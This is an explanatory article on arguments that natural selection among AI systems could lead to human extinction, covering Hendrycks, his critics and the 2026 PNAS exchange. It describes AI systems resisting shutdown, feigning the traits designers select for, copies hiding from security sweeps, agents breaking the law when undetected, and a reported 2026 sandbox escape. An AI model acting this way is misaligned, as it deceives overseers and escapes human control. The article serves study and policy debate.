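# Darwinian competition among AI systems as a route to human extinction through collateral damage

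## What the argument claims and where it comes from

Competition among artificial intelligence (AI) systems is one proposed route to human extinction. According to the argument, some AI systems will have goals and habits that help them gain resources and spread, and over time those systems will crowd out the rest. Competition among the survivors will then use up or ruin what humans need to live. The resulting deaths would be collateral, meaning that no system set out to kill anyone.

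Suppose two industries are each run entirely by AI systems, with their own mines, power stations and machine factories. Both need land and electricity. The first leaves farmland alone and reserves some of its power for nearby towns. The second does neither, so it has more sites and power and builds faster. After some years it can outbid the first industry for every new site. The first can then copy its rival or shrink. Either way, less land grows food and less power reaches the towns, even though neither industry planned to harm the people living there.

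Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* describes a similar pair of nations, both run by AI and no longer in need of their people's labour. One devotes itself to its population's every pleasure. The other spends less on people and more on resources and technology, grows stronger, and might take over the first. The stronger state may eventually decide to dispense with its humans altogether, which would be a deliberate choice rather than collateral damage.

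### What natural selection requires

Natural selection is the change in a population that follows when heritable variants differ in how well they survive and spread. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for it, and Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied them to AI:

1. Variation: the members of the population differ from one another.
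2. Retention, or heredity: later versions resemble the earlier ones they come from.
3. Differences in fitness: some variants leave more copies or successors than others do.

The two industries meet all three conditions. One spares farmland and the other doesn't, each new plant runs on the control software of older plants, and the second industry opens more plants. Fitness here means only how fast a variant leaves copies or successors compared with its rivals, so a fit system need not be good or even especially clever.

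None of these conditions mentions genes. Darwin published decades before anyone knew what DNA did, and as Hendrycks points out, the Price equation, a general mathematical description of evolution, doesn't refer to biology at all. It gives the change in the average value of a trait from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is the value of the trait in an individual, w is the number of successors that individual leaves, w̄ is the average of w across the population, and Δz is the difference between an individual's trait and the average trait of its successors. The first term measures whether individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. It is zero if all individuals have the same trait value or leave the same number of successors. The second term measures how the trait changes between individuals and their successors, and it is zero if copying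 is perfect. If successors drew their traits at random from the old population, the second term would on average cancel the first, and selection would not change the population's average trait.

A small difference in how many copies AI systems leave is enough for one type to almost entirely replace another. Suppose that half of a population of AI systems spares farmland and half takes it, and that the takers leave 1.05 copies for every one that the sparers leave. With perfect copying, the takers' share rises from 50 per cent to about 51.2 per cent in one generation, and after a hundred generations it is above 99 per cent. How long that takes depends on how quickly one generation replaces another. Hendrycks counts generations rather than years because he thinks several AI generations could fit into a matter of minutes. That is speculation about future systems, but the arithmetic holds at any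 speed, as long as the advantage persists.

Retention doesn't require anything like birth, either. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example. People abandoned Microsoft's Internet Explorer, Microsoft issued its last version in 2022, and the company moved to a new browser, Edge, built on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Chrome's design thus spread into a competitor's product. (Human beings made every one of those choices, which turns out to matter a good deal when critics ask what kind of selection this is.)

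The things under selection also don't have to intend anything. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate sooner. The habit spreads because lions with it leave more offspring, and the lions don't need to intend to spread their genes. In neuroevolution, where researchers evolve populations of artificial neural networks, the networks usually don't copy themselves. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* explains that a separate algorithm copies them and adds the mutations. Which networks it copies depends on how well they do at a task.

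In this debate, "selfish" describes behaviour that spreads a system or its lineage at others' expense, and it implies no feelings or conscious motive. A lineage is a line of AI systems, each descended from an earlier one through copying, further training, training a new model on the earlier one's outputs, or redesign.

### The five premises

Natural selection by itself kills nobody. Getting from selection to extinction takes five premises:

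1. Natural selection acts on AI systems.
2. It favours values that help a system gain resources and spread.
3. Systems with such values compete with one another.
4. Their competition destroys what humans need to live.
5. Nobody able to stop the competition does so.

If all five premises are true, humanity dies out, even if no AI system ever aimed at this. The values in the second premise are adaptive values, meaning goals or dispositions that raise the fitness of the systems that have them, whether or not they are morally good.

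Hendrycks bases his main argument on the first two premises, concluding that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish and will have no motivation to cooperate with humans. He expects more harm than help from this, but calls the depth of the consequences hard to predict. The conclusion that humans will go extinct also requires the third, fourth and fifth premises.

Each premise could fail independently of the others. Selection in the relevant sense might never act on AI systems, because people keep deciding which ones to copy, much as farmers decide which cattle to breed. Selection might instead favour honesty and obedience, if customers pay for those traits. One system might defeat all its rivals early, ending the competition before it does much damage to people. The competition might run for centuries and still leave humans enough land, food and clean air. Governments or the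 AI systems themselves might also intervene.

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reject Hendrycks's forecast but accept most of his reasoning about what would follow if it came true. They doubt that even a ruthless market would favour selfish AI systems, because intelligent people plan what the market selects. But they agree that if superintelligent systems came to reproduce on their own, without human supervision, and competed in a truly Darwinian way, the danger to human societies could be grave.

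The argument needs all five premises to be true, so it is less certain than any one of them. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 per cent. The premises aren't independent, though. Hendrycks argues that selfish systems are more likely to take control from humans, and that this loss of control then allows more selfishness. If he is right, the truth of the second premise makes the fifth more likely.

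In a TIME essay, Hendrycks gives a more specific reason to expect the fifth premise to hold. Sceptics often ask why people couldn't just switch a dangerous system off. He answers that people will select against AI systems that are easy to turn off. Once AI runs inside power grids or the internet, disabling it may cause more disruption than anyone will accept. Whether a system can be switched off would then depend on the same selection that the off switch is meant to interrupt. But buyers and regulators can also demand a working off switch, and Hendrycks allows that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent the competitive struggle and so thwart natural selection.

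### Expansion and war

The fourth premise has two quite different versions, and it is worth keeping them apart.

In the expansion version, machine-run mining, energy production, manufacturing and computing grow until they take the land, water and power that people need to survive. People starve or lose the places where they could live. This can happen even if the AI systems never attack one another.

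The computer game Core Wars is a very small model of this kind of crowding. Hackers wrote programs that competed for control of a computer's memory, and a program succeeded by copying itself until its pattern filled most of the available space. Steen Rasmussen and colleagues later built a modified version, VENUS, in which programs could mutate and each memory location received a steady supply of "resources". A program could run only if the stretch of memory it occupied held enough resources, so it could stop running when they ran out, even if no other program targeted it. Farmer and Belin (1990) describe both games in *Artificial Life*. These games can't be used to estimate how much land or power a real AI industry would take, or how fast.

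In the war version, AI systems fight one another and people die in the fighting or from what it leaves behind. Farmer and Belin feared a similar scenario, warning that once self-reproducing war machines were in place, dismantling them might become impossible even if everyone agreed to do it. They thought an escalating war between artificial armies would destroy the participants and give rise to life forms perhaps more hostile than their human ancestors. Their scenario begins with human military rivalry, so it is less purely a struggle between machines than the war version requires, but it shares the important element of a conflict that eventually no one can stop.

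Different measures would prevent the war and expansion versions. A lasting truce between AI systems would end the war version but would not protect people from expansion. It might even make expansion worse, since rivals at peace can put all their resources into building. A firm limit on land and energy use would protect people from expansion but leave them exposed to crossfire. Assessing the expansion version requires evidence about how fast machine industry could grow and how much farmland and fresh water it would need, while assessing the war version requires evidence about weapons, deterrence and how well people could shelter. Each version can also lead to the other, because a system that might be attacked has a reason to grow faster, and one short of land has a reason to attack.

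### History of the idea

The idea is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. In June 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species* appeared, The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that Samuel Butler signed "Cellarius". Butler proposed that usefulness to man shapes machines as natural selection shapes plants and animals, and he expected machines to replace humans as the dominant race on earth.

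Butler thought the machines would treat people kindly, as people treat their horses and dogs, because machines would depend on humans to feed, repair and reproduce them. He added that this complete dependence would last only until the machines' own reproductive organs had developed, and he closed the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, took his remark about kindness as the starting point for a mathematical model of when machines' dependence on humans would favour treating humans well.

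J. Doyne Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and Alletta Belin wrote their essay for a symposium in honour of the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, and it appeared in 1991. They predicted that artificial organisms able to reproduce and evolve would probably emerge within fifty to a hundred years. They expected these organisms to change far faster than animals do, because designers, and eventually the organisms themselves, could deliberately rewrite the "genome" and pass on the improvements. They thought economic and political pressure would drive the organisms toward human levels of complexity, which might bring them into competition with people. They also hoped that these successors might be wiser than we are.

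By 2023, Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, had applied the argument to the AI industry. He attributed the selection pressure to competition between companies and between militaries, which he expects to produce AI agents that replace human workers, deceive people and gain power. He also argued that it isn't enough for some developers to build safe systems if others build less scrupulous ones that outcompete them.

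Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has since given the argument its most widely heard form. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported his example of two chatbots, one slightly more self-interested than the other. The more self-interested one grabs more data centres to make itself smarter, then the most competitive system wins and humans are "left in the dust". Fortune (2026) later reported his comparison of the race between AI companies to the conflicts between bands of apes that, in his view, shaped human tribalism. This comparison is about competition between companies rather than machines, and it is less obvious why that would produce machines that fight for themselves.

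The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published an article on the subject in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on 20 April 2026. According to a summary by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they warned that "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution, may soon emerge and bring special risks. The abstract, partly reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, suggests that such systems could mark a shift in what evolves and the material in which it evolves, and proposes controls on replication.

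Boudry answered the article in PNAS and argued at more length in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry granted that current AI systems may be taking only the first steps toward uncontrolled evolution. But they maintained that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because tests of a complex system's behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures.

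## Whether natural selection acts on AI systems

Hendrycks, his critics Boudry and Friederich, and the three scientists who published in PNAS all think AI systems can meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. They disagree about how much follows from this, because a farmer's cattle also meet these conditions, and no one expects the cattle to take control.

### The three conditions in AI systems

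There would be little variation if a single AI system did everything. Hendrycks imagines a laboratory called OpenMind that discovers a simple algorithm for human-level intelligence, sells it cheaply enough to discourage rivals, and dominates AI as Google dominates search. Most AI systems would then have whatever character OpenMind's researchers intended. He thinks this is highly improbable, because companies, armies and private users want different things and adapt general models to their own purposes, and because many systems working in parallel finish sooner than one system doing tasks in turn.

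Hendrycks cites Fisher's fundamental theorem, a result in evolutionary theory according to which a population adapts at a rate directly proportional to its variation. Selection can therefore act on a hundred customised versions of a chatbot but not on a million identical copies.

AI systems can inherit traits by several routes. Copying a model's parameters, the numbers set during training, passes on everything. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new data, usually for a narrower task, so the new version tends to keep much of the original's behaviour. In distillation, developers train a new model on an older model's outputs, which can pass on behaviour without copying the parameters. Hendrycks counts imitation as a form of heredity and notes that selfish habits could spread this way. He also includes models trained from scratch, since developers reuse successful architectures,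 datasets and training environments.

Selection can spread a trait only if that trait passes from one version to the next. Hendrycks counts any similarity between successive versions as inheritance, but a general resemblance doesn't show that deceptiveness or honesty is heritable. Two models may share an architecture and most of their training data and still differ in how readily they deceive people, if their developers trained that disposition differently.

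Comparing the fitness of AI systems requires some way of counting their successors. Hendrycks uses a broad definition, in which a design spreads when people adopt it, when its maker keeps improving it because it sells, and when competitors imitate it, as other companies imitated TikTok's short clips. These measures can rank systems differently, since a chatbot with a hundred million users might have no successor while a small model that anyone can download might have thousands of fine-tuned descendants.

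*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* uses a stricter standard for what counts as reproduction. It recounts a meeting at which the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy argued that computers would evolve to become humanity's successors. The essay argues that computers can't do this unless they learn to replicate without any human help and keep getting better at it.

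In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry draws on the engineer Eric Drexler, who argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that have to survive. One "system" may consist of dozens of models that start up for a brief task and then stop, so there is no lasting individual with anything at stake.

Selection may still occur despite both points, since training procedures can spread or die out, just as browser designs did. But Drexler's point limits what selection is likely to produce. If it acts on training procedures, it will favor those that people want to keep using, which is very different from producing a machine that protects itself.

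### Why generations set the pace

In the earlier example, the AI systems that take farmland needed about a hundred generations to crowd out almost all those that spare it. With human generations of 25 years, that would take 2,500 years. With a new AI version every year, it would take a century, and with a new version every hour, it would take about four days.

Hendrycks expects something near the fast end. In his scenario, AI systems edit their own code as easily as they edit any other program, eventually hundreds or thousands of times an hour, and millions or billions of generations pass in a human lifetime. A million generations in eighty years is one every 42 minutes, and a billion is one every two and a half seconds. He thinks heredity would still hold at that speed because each version would resemble the one just before it, even if the first and the last had almost nothing in common.

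These speeds assume that selection can keep up with the editing. A generation is complete only once the new versions have faced a test that they pass at different rates. A computer may run such a test in seconds, but a test based on annual profits takes a year, and a safety evaluation by human staff takes as long as the staff need. A thousand untested edits in an hour amount to one large mutation rather than a thousand generations. Human testing therefore slows AI evolution as well as steering it, which gives a hurried developer a reason to cut the testing short.

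*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, repeats Farmer and Belin's argument that AI evolution is likely to be fast because AI systems could pass on deliberate improvements. An article in Stuff describes how a language model might do this by predicting which functions it needs to replicate and survive, then finding and incorporating code that performs them.

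### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two scenarios for AI evolution. In the breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In the ecosystem scenario, AI systems copy themselves and compete in an open environment, and the criteria emerge from the competition. According to the abstract in The Living Library, selfish replication in such environments reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

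In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry reviews examples of selection acting on software. AI developers already act as breeders when they generate many variants of a model, or of its instructions, then keep the best scorers and vary those again. Genetic algorithms, which do the same with candidate solutions to a problem, date from the 1960s. They often beat deliberate design when there are too many combinations to try them all. An example of the ecosystem scenario is Tierra, a computer environment in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time over many generations. Parasites evolve in such environments, as do parasites of those parasites. Researchers keep these programs in sealed environments, so the programs are free only in that nobody picks the winners.

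The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to classify. It keeps an archive of coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write software. It selects one agent, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result on benchmarks. Since the agents' job is coding, a better agent may also be better at rewriting agents. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think techniques like this are gradually approaching the ecosystem scenario. Boudry disagrees, because humans chose the benchmarks, such as the software bugs to fix in SWE-bench, and success on them largely determines which agents leave offspring. He is right that the criteria come from humans, but in a loop like this the breeder's role can shrink to choosing a test in advance. Whatever raises the score will then spread, including tricks that nobody thought to rule out.

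The ecosystem scenario matters for human survival because people and AI systems use some of the same resources. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* gives energy, computing power and data as examples. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that an AI system good at copying itself will eventually divert resources that people need to live. The system wouldn't have to be cleverer than people, since even the simple rabies virus has evolved to manipulate mammals.

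Anything that keeps doubling its use of a limited resource will need all of it sooner or later. Programs that used a millionth of the world's electricity and doubled their use every year would need all of it within about twenty years. But once programs have filled the computers that exist, they can't keep doubling their electricity use by copying themselves. Feral programs might crowd out the software that runs hospitals and water systems, which could kill many people. To cause mass starvation by taking more and more land and fuel, they would also need mines, factories and power stations, or people willing to build these for them.

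Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete, because they think partial control would select for escape. Suppose a million feral copies are running and a thousand of them can hide from a security sweep. The sweep deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies and none of the hidden ones. The hidden copies' share rises from 0.1 per cent to about 9 per cent, and after a second sweep to about 91 per cent. Far fewer copies remain, but sweeps can't find most of them. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics in the same way.

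### Darwinian spaces and dog breeding

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich object that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum, which populations can meet to very different degrees. They use an idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions. Among them are:

- how faithfully copies resemble the original;
- whether some parts specialise in reproduction, as egg and sperm cells do;
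- whether small changes in a trait bring small changes in fitness;
- how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck.

Most animals and plants are paradigm cases of natural selection. Empires are marginal cases because they grow and conquer without producing distinct offspring. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they copy themselves but don't mutate.

AI systems differ from living things, the paradigm of natural selection, in several ways. DNA copying makes roughly one error per 100,000 nucleotides, the units of DNA, and proofreading and repair reduce that rate at least a hundredfold. The few remaining errors supply new variation. Digital copying can be close to perfect, so new variation in AI may have to come from designers, and Boudry and Friederich criticize Hendrycks for leaving the source of variation open. AI designs also change in larger steps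 than living things usually do. And while animals inherit their traits from a few parents, AI companies constantly borrow from one another, which mixes the lines of descent.

Boudry and Friederich think natural selection has less effect when lineages borrow traits from one another. The PNAS paper describes the same kind of borrowing as a reason for alarm. These views can both be right, because borrowing weakens the link between a system's traits and the success of its own descendants but also lets a useful trait reach many lineages at once. If one lineage acquired a way of avoiding shutdown, the trait would be just as dangerous in the lineages that borrowed it.

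Boudry and Friederich consider direction by intelligent agents the most important dimension. Engineers can direct evolution when they create variants and when they choose among them. Boudry and Friederich think the choice matters more, because a breeder who decides which variants survive can use even random variation.

Their main example is dogs, which vary, inherit their behaviour and leave different numbers of puppies, and so meet all of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. But people have often killed dogs that attacked humans, or kept those dogs from breeding, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. Breeders have also deliberately produced fighting dogs. Biologists usually judge domestication by who controls reproduction, so house cats count as only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. This test doesn't measure safety. AI systems that an army selected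 for lethality would count as domesticated if the army controlled every copy.

Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of equivocation. They argue that he shows natural selection acts on AI by using a definition broad enough to include dog breeding, but then predicts selfishness, which they think is typical only of blind selection, where no one chooses the winners. By their account, he sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. They accept that the difference does not affect whether Lewontin's conditions hold, but they think it is decisive for what kind of AI results.

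That is a good objection to inferring selfishness from Lewontin's conditions alone. It is weaker against Hendrycks's other argument, that competition will push people to hand over more and more decisions to AI. If he is right, the people who now act as breeders, choosing which AI systems to develop, may leave those choices to AI.

An AI system might also work out which traits its designers are selecting for and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system aware of its situation would try to subvert its own domestication. But it would have to be selfish already, so the pretence can't explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to explain it, deceptive selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers ever noticing and selecting against it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

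Boudry and Friederich still agree with Hendrycks that feral AI, which copies itself without human supervision, would be dangerous. People could even create it on purpose. In his post about the article, also called *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry borrows an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagines "Robotic Park", a walled jungle where the military leaves millions of robots to fight for control of a factory. The factory then prints more of the winners, without any human choosing which robots reproduce.

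AI systems that began as obedient products might, however, keep some of that obedience for a time after escaping, much as feral dogs keep traits that humans bred into their ancestors. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them.

Losing human control might not lead to blind selection either. Boudry and Friederich suggest that intelligent AI systems could plan their own evolution, deciding which features to keep. But planning within each lineage wouldn't end selection between lineages. If some systems planned to expand and others to stay small, those that expanded would leave more successors.

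### The exchange in PNAS

The April 2026 article in PNAS had already criticised Boudry and Friederich's comparison with domestic animals. Boudry answered with a letter to the journal and the longer essay about brooms. Müller and colleagues replied on 2 July, and Boudry responded to the reply on his own site.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with selective breeding is falsely reassuring. Farmers have bred for fur colour, the taste of milk and the size of corn, none of which helps an animal or plant escape human control. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and humans stay in control because their cognitive ability is superior. Boudry answers that people have spent decades improving chess computers, which now play far better than the best humans but are no harder to control. But a chess program only chooses moves on a board. An agent that can write software and log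 in to other computers has far more ways to act on what it works out, so the chess example is weak evidence about how controllable such agents would be.

They also objected that Boudry and Friederich had assumed central control over copying. Anyone can copy and modify an AI model whose parameters are public. Even if its maker selects for docility, later users may select for engagement or for skill at evading filters. Boudry compares this to medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops and dogs with no central plan. He thinks this variety of aims makes AI systems less likely to all converge on one selfish type. If someone does breed a harmful system, Boudry blames human motives, as with tobacco companies that designed cigarettes to be addictive.

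Boudry is right that selection by many human breeders isn't blind natural selection, but many breeders are much harder to stop than one. A company that controls every copy of a model can withdraw a dangerous version, but no one can do that once thousands of people have their own copies.

In July, Müller and colleagues again warned that tests of a system's outward behaviour could miss rare catastrophic failures. A failure that occurs once in a million uses has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in ten thousand tests. Boudry concedes that relying on such tests carries some risk, but adds that breeders selected dogs by outward traits for thousands of years while knowing nothing about genes.

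How much this matters depends on whether developers remove unwanted traits faster than selection spreads them. In the farmland example, the takers have a 5 per cent advantage. If developers catch 3 per cent of the takers in each generation and retrain them to spare farmland, the takers' share settles at 37 per cent. If developers catch 5 per cent, the takers slowly disappear. So developers can eliminate the takers with quite modest efforts, provided that the takers don't also get better at passing the tests.

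Müller and colleagues say that deception gives AI systems leverage over humans and could help them gain the ability to replicate with heritable variation. Boudry thinks current language models only appear to deceive. In his view, they produce deceptive text where it seems to fit the story because they learned from human writing, and whether the deception succeeds has no effect on a model's future spread. But in the essay about brooms he says that AI laboratories respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining the model and selecting against the behaviour in later releases. If so, a model whose deception goes unnoticed keeps a trait that its makers would otherwise have removed, and its spread does depend on deceiving them successfully.

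Müller and colleagues discuss how near the danger is, citing studies in which current AI systems replicated without explicit instructions and copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They argue that these abilities make a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible, but don't claim that the abilities evolved. For natural selection to take over, the copies would also have to vary, persist and compete.

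Boudry thinks it plausible that AI systems will go feral, by accident or because someone releases them on purpose. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and he accepts that attempts to wipe out feral systems would breed hardier ones. He doesn't expect a catastrophe, because computer viruses, which he considers the closest analogue, haven't caused one. Virus writers and defenders have fought for decades without either side winning permanently. He thinks defenders would track down feral AI with the help of obedient AI, and that only an AI system that improved itself too fast for anyone to respond could kill everybody.

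The comparison with computer viruses is limited because, as Boudry and Friederich themselves say, most viruses don't mutate. Boudry mentions some that do, but decades of containing mostly unchanging programs can't show how well defenders would manage against programs that evolve.

Boudry also observes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill off all their prey. Both depend on the survival of the species they feed on, whereas AI systems competing for land and electricity might not need people at all. Boudry mentions an exception, the large animals that human hunters wiped out in the late Pleistocene, but he says those animals were no match for a uniquely intelligent species, while feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI. This reply assumes that domesticated AI would be strong enough to compete and would stay on our side.

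One dispute concerned the April article's question of whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, while AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misread them, and that they meant a danger whose possible routes people knew in advance and could have restricted. Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped all the routes before 2020, and notes that many epidemiologists had expected influenza to cause the next pandemic. If he is right, regulators may not be able to list every route to feral AI in advance either.

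They also disagree about what to do while the risk remains uncertain. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They want policy to address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion, since some experts think society could collapse. Boudry replies that excessive caution also harms people. He blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution, and opposition to genetically modified rice for blindness from vitamin A deficiency. Both sides support restrictions on self-replicating AI, but they differ on how much other AI development to restrict because of a danger that might be far off.

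### Measurable thresholds

A regulator who wanted to act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems would need to know when an AI system was moving from one to the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that looks for five properties in an AI agent and the software around it:

1. It can create copies or new instances of itself.
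2. Its prompts, memories, tools, code or policies persist from one version to the next.
3. It has ways of changing, such as rewriting its own code, fine-tuning or merging with other models.
4. Something selects among the versions, such as benchmark scores, market success or skill at evading controls.
5. It can act on its surroundings through browsers, cloud computers, robots or an institution's procedures.

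An office assistant that rewrites its own instructions after each task persists, changes and acts on its surroundings. If its owner regularly copies the best-performing assistant to other offices, selection acts on it too, but the owner still controls the copying. If the assistant can rent cloud servers and start new copies there by itself, it has all five properties. An ordinary test of the underlying language model's abilities would not detect this change, because the model itself is no more capable than before.

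Rana and Singh propose requiring developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, merged models and other components that one version can pass to the next. They would bar agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke, and developers would have to show in advance that shutdown works even in unfamiliar conditions.

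Most of these limits are clear enough to enforce, since an agent either can or can't rent a server by itself. Others need thresholds that Rana and Singh don't supply, such as how much persistent memory an agent may have. Lineage records also depend on developers being willing to keep them, and someone who deliberately releases a self-copying version of a public model is unlikely to do so.

### Who selects AI systems now

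In 2025, Boudry described AI systems as still firmly domesticated. Designers, programmers, consumers and regulators supplied the selection pressures, and people decided which systems to build and release. GPT-4, for example, did not outcompete other models in the wild and then reproduce to create GPT-5.

People were still deciding which AI models to release in September 2026, when Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Breeders make a similar choice when they decline to breed an aggressive dog. But OpenAI's control over the model's development had not prevented the fault. Withholding a release also does not necessarily end a lineage, because a developer can reuse the withheld model's data and methods in the next one.

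Competitive pressure can also change what developers are willing to accept. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. That removed a commitment that might have stopped the company from continuing with a line of models it couldn't make safe. Anthropic still decides which models to release, so the change doesn't put AI into the ecosystem scenario.

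In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One commenter on Boudry's later essay cited the incident to argue that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI collapses in such cases. But to start a feral lineage, the agents would also have had to leave lasting copies that varied and multiplied outside human control, and the commenter doesn't claim that they did.

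AI systems are taking over part of the breeders' work. Anthropic says that Claude, its AI model, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision. In Boudry and Friederich's terms, AI now helps to produce the variation, while people keep the more important job of choosing among the results. Supervisors who lack the time or skill to check the work may come to rely on AI systems to check it too. Humans would then still approve each release, but they would choose from candidates that AI systems had designed and graded.

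## Which values selection would favour

The danger from selection among AI systems depends on which ones it favours, and Hendrycks expects it to favour selfish ones. In his example, one company asks an AI agent to plan a marketing campaign and tells it "don't break the law", while a less responsible company tells its agent "don't get caught breaking the law". The agents usually behave alike, but when an illegal shortcut is profitable and hard to detect, only the second agent takes it. Its owner earns more and expands, and other companies copy the agent or fall behind.

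### Why weaker limits can win

Hendrycks reasons that the less constrained agent should do at least as well as its rival, and sometimes better, because it has more options and can ignore the extra ones. Suppose a factory would save $100,000 by dumping waste in a river, and the fine is $1 million. If inspectors catch one dumper in twenty, the average fine is $50,000, so the less constrained agent profits by dumping. If they catch one in five, the average fine is $200,000, so it obeys the law and does no worse than its rival.

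The extra option becomes a disadvantage if the agent misjudges the odds of being caught. An agent that expects inspectors to catch one dumper in twenty, when they catch one in five, loses $100,000 on average each time it dumps. The option can also put customers off, because a client who knows that an agent cheats whenever cheating is safe may worry about being cheated, and may pay more for an agent that never cheats. Weak limits should therefore spread best where the victims are outsiders, such as people downstream who neither choose the agent nor pay for it, and the extinction argument depends on this kind of harm.

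Hendrycks lists other traits that could help a system spread, including welcome ones such as accuracy and efficiency. But a system can also spread by seeming more useful than it is. Gaining money and influence can help it spread too, because they make it better at doing what its creator wants, so the creator keeps using it.

But his definition of selfishness is very broad. He says an AI system that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish. By that standard, an obedient bookkeeping program could be selfish if it sold well enough to replace bookkeepers. Selection then favours selfishness almost by definition, since it favours whatever spreads. The extinction argument depends on a much more specific disposition to keep acquiring resources even when people will die without them. Showing that selection favours the bookkeeping program doesn't show that it favours that disposition.

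Hendrycks also argues from history that the fittest AI models have had fewer and fewer safety properties. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Its successors learned for themselves and performed better, but even their developers couldn't fully explain their decisions. This history does show that developers will give up transparency, which they value, for better performance, but an opaque system isn't necessarily selfish.

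### How a small advantage grows

Suppose that one AI system in a hundred follows the weaker instruction, and that these systems leave 10 per cent more copies per generation than the others. The ratio between the two types starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. In general:

pₙ / (1 − pₙ) = p₀ / (1 − p₀) × (w₁ / w₂)ⁿ

Here p₀ is the variant's starting share, pₙ is its share after n generations, and w₁ and w₂ are the numbers of copies that the variant and its rivals leave. The variant reaches half of the population when 1.1ⁿ = 99, so n = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 generations. After another 48 generations, it makes up 99 per cent.

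Starting out rare delays the variant surprisingly little. If it began as one system in a million, it would make up half the population after about 145 generations. The size of the advantage matters far more. Starting from 1 per cent, a variant that left 1 per cent more copies would need about 460 generations to reach half, and one that left 0.1 per cent more would need about 4,600.

This calculation assumes that the advantage stays the same however common the variant becomes. Cheating often brings less advantage as it spreads, because customers grow wary and inspectors check more closely. If the advantage fell steadily and vanished once cheats made up 30 per cent of the population, their share would stop rising there. The advantage could also grow as the variant spread, because courts might be unable to keep up once many agents broke the law.

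The formula also leaves out chance, which matters when a variant is very rare. If a new variant begins as a single copy, and each copy leaves a random number of successors averaging 1.1, the variant has only about an 18 per cent chance of not dying out. A dangerous variant might therefore have to arise several times before it spread, but an AI company that releases a million copies at once removes most of this protection.

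Finally, the calculation assumes that a system's current success predicts the success of its descendants. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) replaces random mutation with deliberate design, in which each AI system shapes its successors. In this model, a lineage's long-run growth matters as well as its current fitness. Suppose one lineage multiplies by 1.1 every generation, while another of the same initial size holds steady at first but designs better successors, so its growth factor rises by 1 per cent each generation. The improving lineage is larger after 21 generations. Measuring which systems spread fastest today could therefore identify the wrong winner, and nothing in the example determines whether the better designers are kind or ruthless.

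### Why cooperation might leave humans out

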